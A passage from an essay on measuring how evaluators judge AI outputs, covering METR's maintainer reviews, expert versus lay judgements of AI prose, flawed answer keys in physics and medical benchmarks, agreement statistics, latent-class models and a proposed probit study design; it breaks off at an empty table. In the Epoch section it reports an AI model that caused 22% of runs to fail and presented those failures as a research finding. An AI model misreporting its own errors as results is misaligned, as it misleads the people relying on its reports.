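METR qualifies the study's findings. The AI models had one attempt at each problem, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally accompany a review, and they ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI changes. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so later models may do better.

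### Dividing by 68%

METR's scaling is meant to allow for maintainers who sometimes reject good work. It is tempting to read the scaled score as the share of AI changes that are sound, but that requires an assumption about faulty changes. Let a be the share of changes that maintainers accept, s the share that are sound, and g the share of faulty changes that maintainers accept by mistake. If they accept 68% of sound changes, then:

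a = 0.68s + g(1 − s)

s = (a − g) / (0.68 − g)

This is the earlier inversion formula, written for acceptances instead of flags. Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer only if g is zero, meaning that maintainers never accept a faulty change. Suppose they accept 34% of a model's changes. If g is zero, the estimated share of sound changes is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. If they accept a tenth of faulty changes, it is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%.

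The error in METR's own results is probably smaller, because the main analysis counted every change that failed the tests as rejected, so maintainers could mistakenly accept a faulty change only if it had passed. With the averages above, if maintainers accepted a tenth of the faulty changes that passed, the estimated share of sound changes would fall from about 33% to 29%. This assumes that the tests never reject a sound change, which seems close to the truth. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid changes for only one problem.

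The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human changes. The plausible range is roughly 55% to 80%, and METR's published margins don't account for this uncertainty. A model with a 34% acceptance rate could therefore have a scaled score from about 43% to 62%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, because these were already part of the software. If that made them more willing to accept those changes, the baseline is too high and the scaled scores for AI are too low.

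### Is rejecting a merged change a mistake?

The maintainers rejected 15 of the 47 human changes, although their projects had accepted all of them. The scaling treats these rejections as errors. But the projects' standards may have risen since then, or the reviewer may always have been stricter than the colleague who merged the change. The study itself could also have made the maintainers more critical. METR paid a bonus for reviews that other maintainers rated as high quality, and a review that finds something wrong may look more thorough.

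The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way there, so they considered at least half of the changes they rejected nearly ready. METR takes this as a sign that the last stage of review is partly subjective. The ratings are consistent with random error, but also with maintainers clearly seeing a small defect and deciding that it mattered.

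The size of the gap depends on the pass mark. When METR used the same ratings but counted an AI change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the unscaled gap between tests and maintainers fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. About a third of the gap therefore came from changes the maintainers considered nearly ready.

The right figure to use depends on whether maintainers rejected the human changes by mistake. If they did, they probably rejected some sound AI changes by mistake too, and the scaled 33% is the fairer estimate. If the standard has instead risen, the rejected human changes fail to meet it, and the unscaled 23% is closer to the share of AI changes that do. The 33% would then be a comparison with work that the projects used to accept.

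A second review of the same changes would help settle this. A second maintainer would overturn many of the rejections if they were random errors, but would tend to reject the same changes for the same reasons if the standard had changed. In METR's study, only one maintainer judged each change.

### Writers and readers judge AI prose

Literary prose has no equivalent of the tests that can at least show whether a program runs. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models received the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

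The writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. They chose either the better-written passage or the one closer to the original author's style. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage, with the paper's odds ratios in brackets.

| AI passages | Question | Writers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI |
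|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Writing quality | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Prompted | Style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Fine-tuned | Writing quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

An odds ratio of 0.13 here means less than an eightfold preference for human writing. The paper also gives percentages for the fine-tuned passages, and there each odds ratio is about the square of the ordinary odds. The percentages for the prompted passages are estimates based on the same relationship.

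When judging the quality of the prompted passages, general readers chose the AI passage significantly more than half the time, while the writers strongly preferred the human one. This suggests that the groups valued different things. If general readers simply couldn't tell the passages apart, they would have chosen the AI passage about half the time. A difference in readiness to flag failures can't explain the result either, because every reader had to pick one passage from each pair.

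General readers, however, agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted passages little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the writers. The 57% is an average over very different tastes, and some of the choices may have been close to random.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons people gave, using the same writers but a smaller group of 131 lay judges. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The writers preferred human prose in 82.7% of pairs before fine-tuning and AI prose in 62% afterwards. These figures use the majority verdict of three judges per pair, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares of individual choices in the table.

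The judges' reasons are weaker evidence than defect labels would be, because a lay judge who doesn't mention a cliché may have missed it or not minded it. To find out which, the researchers could have pointed out the clichés and asked the lay judges to choose again.

Fine-tuning changed the writers' verdicts, probably by changing the prose rather than their standard. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the writers tended to reject the passages that the detector rated most machine-like, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of the link. General readers did not penalise machine-like passages even before fine-tuning.

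The reversal also makes it unlikely that the writers were simply hostile to AI. But the two conditions differed in more than fine-tuning, since the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model and covered 30. The writers had also produced all the human passages in the study, so they may have preferred prose that followed habits they had learned on similar courses.

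Several weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them they had preferred some AI passages. Some began to question their criteria for good writing. Others placed more weight on the process and intention behind a text than on its quality. Someone who takes that view might reject a passage they had earlier preferred, even though the text is the same. Researchers who ask evaluators to judge an output again should therefore reveal facts about the output but not who wrote it, unless authorship is part of the standard.

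### Work that an employer would accept

The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on its own work and grades them by the standard it expects of its employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt without human help.

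The best two models met 65% of the items on Epoch's rubric, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that Epoch would have rejected or revised every task if a person had submitted it. The same work therefore has a failure rate of 35% when counted by rubric item and 100% when counted by task.

Their examples include both kinds of defect. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, and presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Almost anyone who understood what had happened would call that a failure. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 made a chart that Epoch considered cluttered, and Epoch's designer made a simpler one. Some readers might have liked the extra information.

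*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models also fell short. None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

Epoch's choice of tasks also affects these failure rates. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If it keeps dropping tasks that models can do, models will always appear to fail at most of Epoch's work.

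### Whose standard should count?

The best argument for expert standards is that users often can't see how a defect will hurt them. In *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, which sells AI training data, a client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale were delayed.

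Anna might have rated the answer as excellent, but she would probably call the omission a failure if someone told her about the deadline. If so, the tax expert is applying a standard Anna already holds, with knowledge she lacks, and their verdicts differ partly because the expert noticed a failure that Anna missed.

Expert standards can also protect people other than the user. The person who reported the crash may never open the code again, but the maintainers will have to look after both copies of the function for years. If evaluators considered only the user's satisfaction, they would overlook this extra work.

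An output made for ordinary users should generally satisfy them, and experts may care about things that don't affect its purpose. A script that someone will run once and delete doesn't need to follow scikit-learn's conventions. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that general readers resemble book buyers more than trained writers do, so a publisher who wants to predict sales should pay more attention to general readers.

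Experts may also favour work that looks like their own. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated research ideas based on their own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled theirs, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was novel. Social scientists tolerated more risk than life scientists, so the standard also depended on the field. Senior social scientists were the harshest critics, but Evans considers their scepticism justified because the models did worst in fields that depend heavily on context and interpretation.

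A user's standard can be strict. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects such as architecture and video editing, human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept an AI agent's work as at least as good as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026), the best agent met that standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the benchmark was released.

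The choice between expert and ordinary standards can often wait until users have seen what the experts saw. If users then agree that the output fails, as Anna probably would, they accepted it at first only because they lacked information. If they still disagree, it matters who has to deal with the defect. The maintainers have good reason to overrule a user who doesn't mind duplicated code, because they have to maintain it. A reader who still enjoys a story after its clichés are pointed out does the writers no harm, so they have much less reason to call the story a failure on that reader's behalf.

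## When the experts may be wrong

Counting hits and false alarms requires an answer key, a record of which outputs are faulty. The key is often written by another expert, who can miss faults too. Mistakes in the key distort the reviewers' scores and can lower the scores of the most skilled reviewers the most.

### How a flawed key penalises skill

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty but the key lists only 50 of them. An expert with a true hit rate of 0.90 and a true false-alarm rate of 0.05 flags 90 of the faulty outputs and 45 of the 900 sound ones. If the expert is equally likely to catch a fault whether or not the key lists it, 45 of the 90 correct flags fall on unlisted faults. Scored against the key, those 45 count as false alarms, along with the 45 real false alarms. The expert therefore appears to have a false-alarm rate of 90 / 950, or about 0.095, almost double the true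 rate.

The apparent hit rate is still 0.90, because the expert caught 45 of the 50 listed faults. But d' drops from 2.93 to 2.59 and c from 0.18 to 0.02, so some of the expert's skill now looks like a lower threshold.

The table compares the expert with two novices who have the same true false-alarm rate. The first novice's misses are unrelated to the key's omissions. The second novice catches 45 of the faults listed in the key and none of the faults it omits, perhaps because this novice learned the subject from the person who wrote the key.

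| Reviewer | True H | True F | True d' | H by the key | F by the key | d' by the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 2.59 |
| Novice, independent of the key | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.50 | 0.074 | 1.45 |
| Novice with the key's blind spots | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.52 | 0.90 | 0.047 | 2.95 |

The second novice scores better than the expert against the key, despite finding half as many faults. The same thing happens with medical tests. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, a flawed reference usually makes a test look worse than it is if the two err independently, but better if their errors are strongly related. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was badly wrong only when one test shared the reference's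 errors and the other did not. A comparison of experts and novices has this problem if the key's author tends to make the same mistakes as one group but not the other.

A key can also list faults that don't exist, which distorts the results more when real faults are rare. If the key also listed 20 of the sound outputs as faulty, the expert would correctly pass 19 of them, and each would count as a miss. The apparent hit rate would fall to 46 / 70, or 0.66, and d' to 1.71.

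An analyst who knows the key's hit rate and false-alarm rate can correct for its errors. Sherwin (2022) derives the formulas for medical tests in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*. The first step is the same inversion that corrects a reported failure rate. In the original example, the key lists 5% of the outputs as faulty, with a hit rate of 0.50 and no false alarms, so the true failure rate is 0.05 / 0.50 = 10%, and the key missed 50 faults. If the expert caught 90% of those as well, 45 of the 90 apparent false alarms were correct reports. The other 45 were actual false alarms, which gives a false-alarm rate of 45 / 900, or 5%. Such corrections assume that the reviewer and the key err independently (*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*). They also require an estimate of the key's accuracy, for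 example from an earlier validation study.

### When the AI was right and the key was wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished research problems that physicists supplied with their own answers. The researchers first marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, and Astra's answer was right in all of these cases. Astra's final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50.

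Disagreement with the key led to these corrections, so a mistake that Astra and a physicist both made could have gone unnoticed. The answers were hard-to-guess numbers, so a match is good evidence that both were right. But they could still have made the same mistake, because many problems adapted calculations from published papers and some physicists had used AI tools to solve theirs.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found far more errors of this kind in six older physics benchmarks. Physicists reviewed the problems and traced 308 apparent AI errors to their sources. In 194 cases the question or its reference answer was defective, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. Only 19 were the AI model's own errors. One reference answer gave −√2 as the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative.

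For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only the 250 questions on which the benchmark had rejected the AI model's answer, not the 252 on which it had accepted it. They could therefore find correct answers that had been rejected, but not wrong answers that had been accepted. They also saw a preliminary review by an AI system, which may have influenced them. On the other two benchmarks, specialists reviewed questions regardless of how the AI had answered and found defects in 51 of 106, so defects were common even when questions weren't selected for rejected answers.

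The physicists didn't always agree with one another either. Two of them reviewed 196 of the rejected answers and agreed on 71% of them. In most of the 56 disagreements, one blamed the question and the other blamed the grader. Only 22 were about whether the AI model was at fault, but that is more than the 12 model errors in the final count for these four benchmarks. A third review settled each disagreement. Even if the third reviewers had blamed the AI model in all 22, it would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases, so the main finding doesn't depend on their decisions.

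### Why 85% agreement can mean very little

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer were correct, compared with 86.2% of those by GPT-5.2, the most accurate of three AI reviewers. But 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the best human reviewer's.

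These results depend on the scientists' verdicts. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged the same criticisms. The two scientists agreed 84.7% of the time on whether the 568 human-written criticisms were correct, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.12.

The published figures imply that both scientists called 470 of these criticisms correct and 11 incorrect, and that they split on the other 87. If the splits went equally in each direction, each scientist called 90.4% of the criticisms correct. Two people who gave that verdict at random 90.4% of the time would agree on 0.904² + 0.096² = 82.7% of the criticisms. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

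kappa = (0.847 − 0.827) / (1 − 0.827) = 0.12

Kim and colleagues attribute the low kappa to a known paradox that arises when nearly all verdicts are the same. They prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which puts chance agreement at about 17% here and gives a score of 0.81. The high score is reasonable as a measure of how often two scientists give the same verdict. But the "incorrect" verdicts matter most for counting faults, and when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 20% of the time. For AI-written criticisms, raw agreement was similar, at 87.6%, but the second scientist confirmed about 54% of the "incorrect" verdicts, and kappa was 0.47.

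The instructions may have caused some of the disagreement. Scientists had to choose "not correct" if they had even a slight doubt, including doubt about whether the criticism was clearly stated. They had no training session to settle how to apply this rule.

Neither kappa nor AC1 measures accuracy. If the two scientists were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, their verdicts on the human-written criticisms would fit either row of this table equally well.

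| Share of criticisms that are wrong | Wrong criticisms each scientist catches | Sound criticisms each scientist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 73% | 8% |
| 17% | 32% | 5% |

In the first row, the scientists are good at spotting wrong criticisms, and there are very few of them. In the second, they miss two-thirds of the wrong criticisms. Agreement is the same in both rows, so we can't tell the two cases apart by measuring it.

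Two people can also agree because neither checked. One scientist in the study wrote that three criticisms of the same paper seemed reasonable, while admitting to not being an expert in the procedure. A second scientist could also have accepted them because they seemed reasonable.

### Adjudication and automatic checks

One way to improve a key is adjudication, in which another expert decides disputed cases. The adjudicator should not know who gave which verdict or whether an AI system wrote the answer. Asking for written reasons also helps, because people find mistakes when they have to explain themselves. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants wrote questions to test AI models and had to write full solutions. Several participants found mistakes in their own answers while writing the solutions, even though neither the AI models nor the other participants saw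 them during the evaluation.

An adjudicator who sees only disputed cases can't correct a mistake that everyone made. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, included some undisputed cases. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys for 612 questions without seeing how other AI models had answered them. Most were questions that the leading models disagreed on or that all twelve models had missed, but 60 were ones that all twelve had solved, so the auditor could not assume that a question was suspect just because it was in the sample. It objected to 136 keys, and a second reviewer, told to defend the key, upheld 125 of the objections. Leaving out those questions raised every AI model's accuracy by two to three points but barely changed their ranking.

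However, both reviewers in that audit were AI models and may have shared mistaken beliefs with the models they were helping to evaluate. On 94 questions that all twelve models got wrong according to the answer key, at least eight chose the same answer. The second reviewer rejected the key and chose that shared answer on 45 of them. The key may have been wrong on those questions, or the reviewer may have made the same mistake as the other models.

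Some outputs can be checked without relying on a reviewer's opinion. Tests can show whether a program gives the right results, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. But someone still has to write the tests or the formal statement, and a flawless proof may prove something slightly different from what its author intended. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a tax benchmark that used a program to generate its reference answers. The program had left out a rule that a certain amount could not fall below zero, and adding it changed 27 of the 300 answers.

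Automatic graders can also reject correct answers because of how they are written. In one benchmark problem that Ansari and colleagues reviewed, the AI model gave the tension in a rope as P / (3√6) and the key gave it as √6P / 18. The two are equal, but the grader gave the answer no credit because it compared how they were written. Grader errors accounted for 40 of the 56 rejected answers on that benchmark.

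### Inferring the truth from several judges

When nobody can check the outputs directly, a statistical model may be able to infer which ones are faulty from several judges' verdicts. Dawid and Skene published an influential method in 1979, with anaesthetists' assessments of patients as their example. Applied to AI outputs, it works as follows:

1. Guess which outputs are faulty, for example by majority vote.
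2. Treat the guess as a key, and use it to estimate the failure rate p and each judge's H and F.
3. Use these estimates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each output is faulty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

The method gives more weight to accurate judges. Suppose that it estimates a failure rate of 20%, an H of 0.90 and F of 0.05 for an expert, and an H of 0.50 and F of 0.10 for each of two novices. If only the expert flags an output, the odds that it is faulty are:

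(0.20 / 0.80) × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.50 / 0.90)² = 1.39

This is a probability of 58%, so the method would call the output faulty, although a majority vote would pass it.

The verdicts must contain enough information to estimate all the unknowns. With two judges, there are four possible patterns of verdicts on an output, because both, either one or neither may flag it. The four proportions add up to 100%, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns: the failure rate and each judge's H and F. With a third judge, there are seven independent proportions and seven unknowns, which is just enough, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains.

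Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two judges are enough if they review two batches with different failure rates. Each batch gives three independent proportions, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns, because the second batch adds only its own failure rate. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the formula for the share of outputs that both judges flag:

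P(both flag) = pH₁H₂ + (1 − p)F₁F₂

The formulas for the other patterns are similar. The table shows the expected results for the expert and one of the novices, with 1,000 outputs in each batch.

| Who flags the output | Batch A (20% faulty) | Batch B (40% faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 94 | 183 |
| Expert only | 126 | 207 |
| Novice only | 86 | 77 |
| Neither | 694 | 533 |

An analyst who had only these eight counts could work out both failure rates and both reviewers' H and F. The second batch helps because it differs from the first only in its mix of faulty and sound outputs, so the differences between the columns show how verdicts on the two kinds of output differ. The same counts also fit a mirror-image solution in which every faulty output is sound and every sound one faulty. The analyst can rule it out by assuming that the reviewers are more likely to flag faulty outputs than sound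 ones. With real samples, the estimates would have margins of error, which would be wide if the two batches' failure rates were similar.

The method assumes that each judge's H and F are the same in both batches, which is hard to ensure for AI outputs. An easy set of tasks and a hard one would probably have different failure rates, but faults in the hard set might also be harder to see. Reviewers may also flag outputs more readily once they notice that faults are common. It would be safer to mix outputs from the same sources in different proportions without telling the reviewers, although they might still notice the difference.

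### When judges share a blind spot

These models usually also assume conditional independence. For medical tests, *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains, this means that once you know whether an animal is infected, the result of one test doesn't help you predict the result of the other. For reviewers, it means that when one misses a fault, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it.

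Shared blind spots break this assumption, and the results may not reveal this. Suppose that the true failure rates in the two batches are 30% and 60%, but a third of the faults look exactly like sound outputs to both reviewers. The reviewers flag the remaining faults at the rates in the earlier example. The counts would be the same as in the table, so the Hui–Walter model would fit them perfectly but again wrongly estimate failure rates of 20% and 40%. It would also put the expert's hit rate at 0.90 when it is really about 0.62.

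Adding more judges doesn't help if they all miss the same faults, and it can make the one judge who catches them look less accurate. In the opening example, suppose that several novices replace the key, and none of them can tell the 50 unlisted faults from sound outputs. The Dawid–Skene method would classify those faulty outputs as sound and count the expert's 45 correct flags on them as false alarms. The expert's false-alarm rate would again be about 0.095.

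AI judges may be especially likely to share blind spots. Kim and colleagues had three AI models judge criticisms that two scientists had also judged. When a criticism was correct, the models agreed with one another on its significance 85% to 89% of the time, while the scientists agreed 60% of the time. The researchers had no direct evidence of whether the models' shared view was closer to the truth. They found that GPT-5.4's mistakes often involved dismissing a valid criticism because the paper partly answered it. If the other models did the same, a Dawid–Skene analysis could mark scientists as mistaken for accepting such criticisms.

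Some statistical models allow judges' errors to be related. But *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that the estimates then depend on which model the analyst chooses, and the judges' verdicts alone may not show which model is right. Outside evidence can show this, such as results from an executable test or from a specialist in another field who checks some of the outputs that every judge passed.

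### When no key exists

Sometimes experts agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as a failure. In that case there is no correct answer to put in an answer key, and a report can be called a false alarm only by a particular standard. A Dawid–Skene analysis would still produce error rates, but it would probably treat the most common opinion as the truth and rate anyone who disagreed as a poor judge.

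The significance ratings in the study by Kim and colleagues come close to this situation. Both scientists called 743 of the criticisms correct and then rated how much each mattered. They both considered 40% significant, 12% marginal and 7% not worth including in the review. They disagreed on the remaining 40%. Some of these disagreements may have been about facts, such as whether a change would improve the paper, but others were probably about what makes a paper better.

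An analyst can still report a range for the share of correct criticisms that at least one of the scientists would leave out. It runs from 7%, the share both would leave out, to 48%, depending on how many of the disagreements involved the lowest rating. Asking the same scientists to rate the criticisms again later would show whether they hold stable views or are partly guessing.

Comparing AI models may not require a single standard. If model A has fewer failures than model B by every standard the experts defend, A is the better choice for that work, whichever standard is right. If the ranking depends on the standard, the experts' verdicts can't settle which model is better, and whoever chooses the model has to decide which failures matter more.

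## A study that separates evaluator skill from model quality

Suppose experts review one AI model, novices review another, and the experts report more failures. The gap could come from the models or from the evaluators. To find out which, researchers need both groups to judge the same outputs by the same standard, and they need to know in advance whether some of those outputs are faulty.

### The design

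1. Researchers write tasks at three or more levels of difficulty. They rate the difficulty before any model attempts the tasks, for example by how long a specialist would need.
2. At least two models attempt every task, and the researchers save the outputs. Everyone judges these saved outputs, so nobody gets better answers by writing better prompts.
3. The researchers turn some of the outputs into known-faulty and known-good items. They leave a random sample of the other outputs from each model as it is.
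4. They write one standard that says what counts as a failure.
5. They assign items at random so that experts and novices judge the same ones. They hide the models' names, and nobody sees both the faulty and the sound version of the same output.
6. For each item, the evaluator decides whether it fails, rates their confidence, and says what the fault is.

The study uses the known items to measure evaluator skill. These items can't show how often a model fails, because the researchers chose how many of them would be faulty, so the study uses the untouched outputs to measure model quality.

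Researchers should test evaluators' subject knowledge and their skill with AI separately, or the study won't show which kind of expertise affected the results. At the end, they should also ask evaluators to guess which model wrote each output, because evaluators can recognize a model by its style even when its name is hidden.

The outputs also have to be presented the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations that came with varying accounts of how an assistant had reached them. The most affected model rejected 58% of correct recommendations when they came with no account and 96% when they came with the most detailed one.

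Chen and colleagues also recorded whether a model that rejected a faulty recommendation named the requirement that the recommendation broke, which they call a "right-reason hit". In their study, 98% of hits were right-reason hits, but human evaluators may more often reject a faulty item for the wrong reason. Suppose an expert flags 78% of faulty items and 20% of sound ones. If the expert also finds an imaginary problem in 20% of the faulty items whose real fault they missed, between five and six of every 78 hits are due to luck.

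A study of skill should therefore count a hit only if the evaluator names the right fault. But someone who flags outputs at random will then have false alarms and almost no hits, which makes d' strongly negative, so d' is worth calculating from all flags as well. Correcting a reported failure rate requires the hit rate from all flags, because the reported rate includes flags that were right only by luck.

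### Two extra arms

The main arm removes differences in tasks and standards. Two more arms put them back one at a time.

| Arm | Who chooses the tasks | Standard | What it adds to the main arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Researchers | Written | – |
| Own tasks | Evaluators | Written | Effect of task choice |
| Own standard | Researchers | Evaluator's own | Effect of different standards |

In the own-tasks arm, evaluators choose tasks from the researchers' list, so the outputs already exist and nobody's prompting skill affects them. The same panel then reviews the outputs without knowing who chose which tasks. If the panel reports failures in 40% of outputs for the experts' tasks and 25% for the novices', the 15-point gap comes from the choice of tasks. The true gap may be larger, because the panel will probably miss more faults in harder work. A fixed list also leaves out tasks that only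 an expert would think of.

In the own-standard arm, evaluators judge the same items as in the main arm but decide for themselves what counts as a failure. If experts flag 38% of a model's outputs by their own standard and 32% by the written one, their own standard adds six percentage points. The two arms should use different evaluators, since anyone who has read the written standard may keep using it.

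If the same people have to take part in two arms, they need different items in each, and one set may be harder. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a study in which some analysts judged one set of images before training and another afterwards, while the rest judged the sets in the opposite order, so any difference in difficulty cancelled out. Training raised the analysts' d' for telling AI-generated images from real ones by 0.36, with no significant change in c.

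### Making faulty and sound items

The simplest way to make a matched pair is to verify that an output is correct, then copy it and add one fault. If evaluators flag the copy more often than the original, the fault must be the reason.

Asking an AI model to write the faulty version may not work. When Peh and colleagues told a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused, and sometimes revealed the plan by explaining why. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied. These errors are of types common in machine-written summaries, such as claims the source doesn't support and omissions of important points.

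Planted errors also need to be the right difficulty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing systems. The systems caught the first set too easily, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting information. The best system then caught 71 and the worst 30. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the models caught more than 99% of errors, which leaves almost no room for one evaluator to outperform another. A pilot study can identify errors that some people catch and others miss. *EduPanel* found that the catch rate depends heavily on the size of the error, so both groups need the same mix of error sizes.

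Sound items need as much care as flawed ones. Litvak's study planted errors in real papers that probably already had flaws. A comment about something other than a planted error could therefore be correct, so the study couldn't count false alarms. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66 planted errors, while a commercial tool called Reviewer3 made 125 comments and caught 30. GPT-5.5 may have caught more because it was better at finding errors or just because it made more comments.

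Earlier acceptance doesn't prove that an item is sound either. METR found that maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes their projects had already merged. Several specialists should check each supposedly sound item against the written standard, and use an executable test where one exists. Statistical methods that infer the truth from evaluators' verdicts can't replace these checks, because they miss faults that all the evaluators miss. Dropping items on which the specialists disagree makes the answer key more reliable, but it also makes the test easier, so d' will be higher than in ordinary work.

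### The probit model

A probit mixed model can estimate d' and c for each group from individual judgements. Unlike a calculation from each group's total hits and false alarms, it allows for dependence among one person's twenty judgements and for items that are hard for everyone. Samara (2026) explains the method in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments* using speed-dating, where each person judges whether several partners are interested and several people judge each partner.

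For this study, the model could be:

z(chance of a flag) = b₀ + b₁ × truth + b₂ × expert + b₃ × truth × expert + b₄ × model + evaluator effect + item effect

Truth is +0.5 for a faulty item and −0.5 for a sound one. Expert is 1 for experts and 0 for novices. Model is +0.5 for one AI model and −0.5 for the other.

For a typical novice, averaged over the two AI models, z(H) is b₀ + b₁/2 and z(F) is b₀ − b₁/2. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d' = b₁, and multiplying their sum by −0.5 gives c = −b₀. The same steps for experts give d' = b₁ + b₃ and c = −(b₀ + b₂). So b₃, the interaction between truth and expertise, is the difference in sensitivity between experts and novices, and b₂, the expertise term, is how much lower the experts' threshold is.

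This reading of b₂ depends on how the researchers code truth. Samara mostly uses 0 for sound and 1 for faulty, which makes c equal to −(b₀ + b₁/2). With that coding, b₂ is only the difference between the groups' z(F), and the difference in c also depends on b₃.

The term b₄ shows whether evaluators flag one AI model's outputs more readily than another's, regardless of whether the outputs are faulty, perhaps because of the writing style. It does not measure the model's quality. The analysis should also include an interaction between truth and AI model to show whether one model's faults are harder to spot.

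The evaluator effect allows each person to have their own threshold and sensitivity, and the item effect allows some items to attract more flags than others. Leaving these effects out usually makes the margins of error too small. When they are included, the estimates describe a typical evaluator judging a typical item, so d' will usually be somewhat higher than if it were calculated from pooled flags.

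### Confidence ratings and perfect scores

Researchers can use confidence ratings to see what would happen if evaluators used other thresholds for flagging an item. Suppose experts rate each item on a six-point scale from "certainly sound" to "certainly faulty". Counting only "certainly faulty" as a flag gives one point on an ROC curve, counting the top two ratings gives the next, and so on.

| Lowest rating counted as a flag | H | F |
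|---|---|---|
| Certainly faulty | 33% | 2% |
| Probably faulty | 58% | 8% |
| Possibly faulty | 78% | 20% |
| Possibly sound | 92% | 42% |
| Probably sound | 98% | 67% |

Every row has a d' of about 1.61, so these experts fit the equal-variance model. A plot of z(H) against z(F) would be a straight line with a slope of 1. If the evidence from faulty items had 1.5 times the standard deviation of the evidence from sound ones, the slope would be about 0.67, and d' would depend on which row the researchers used. Samara notes that an ordinal version of the probit model can use all the ratings at once and often estimates d' more precisely.

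Some evaluators will catch every fault or raise no false alarms. The usual correction for this adds half to the number of flags and one to the number of items, which makes the score depend on how many items the evaluator judged. An evaluator with a perfect record gets a d' of about 3.4 on ten faulty and ten sound items, but about 5.2 on a hundred of each. Groups that judge different numbers of items could therefore appear to differ in skill. Samara recommends relying on the mixed model instead where possible, because it pulls extreme scores based on few items towards the group average.

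### A worked example

Suppose a pilot has 100 faulty and 100 sound items, and each item is judged by one expert and one novice. The example does not account for lucky hits and uses pooled flags.

| Group | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
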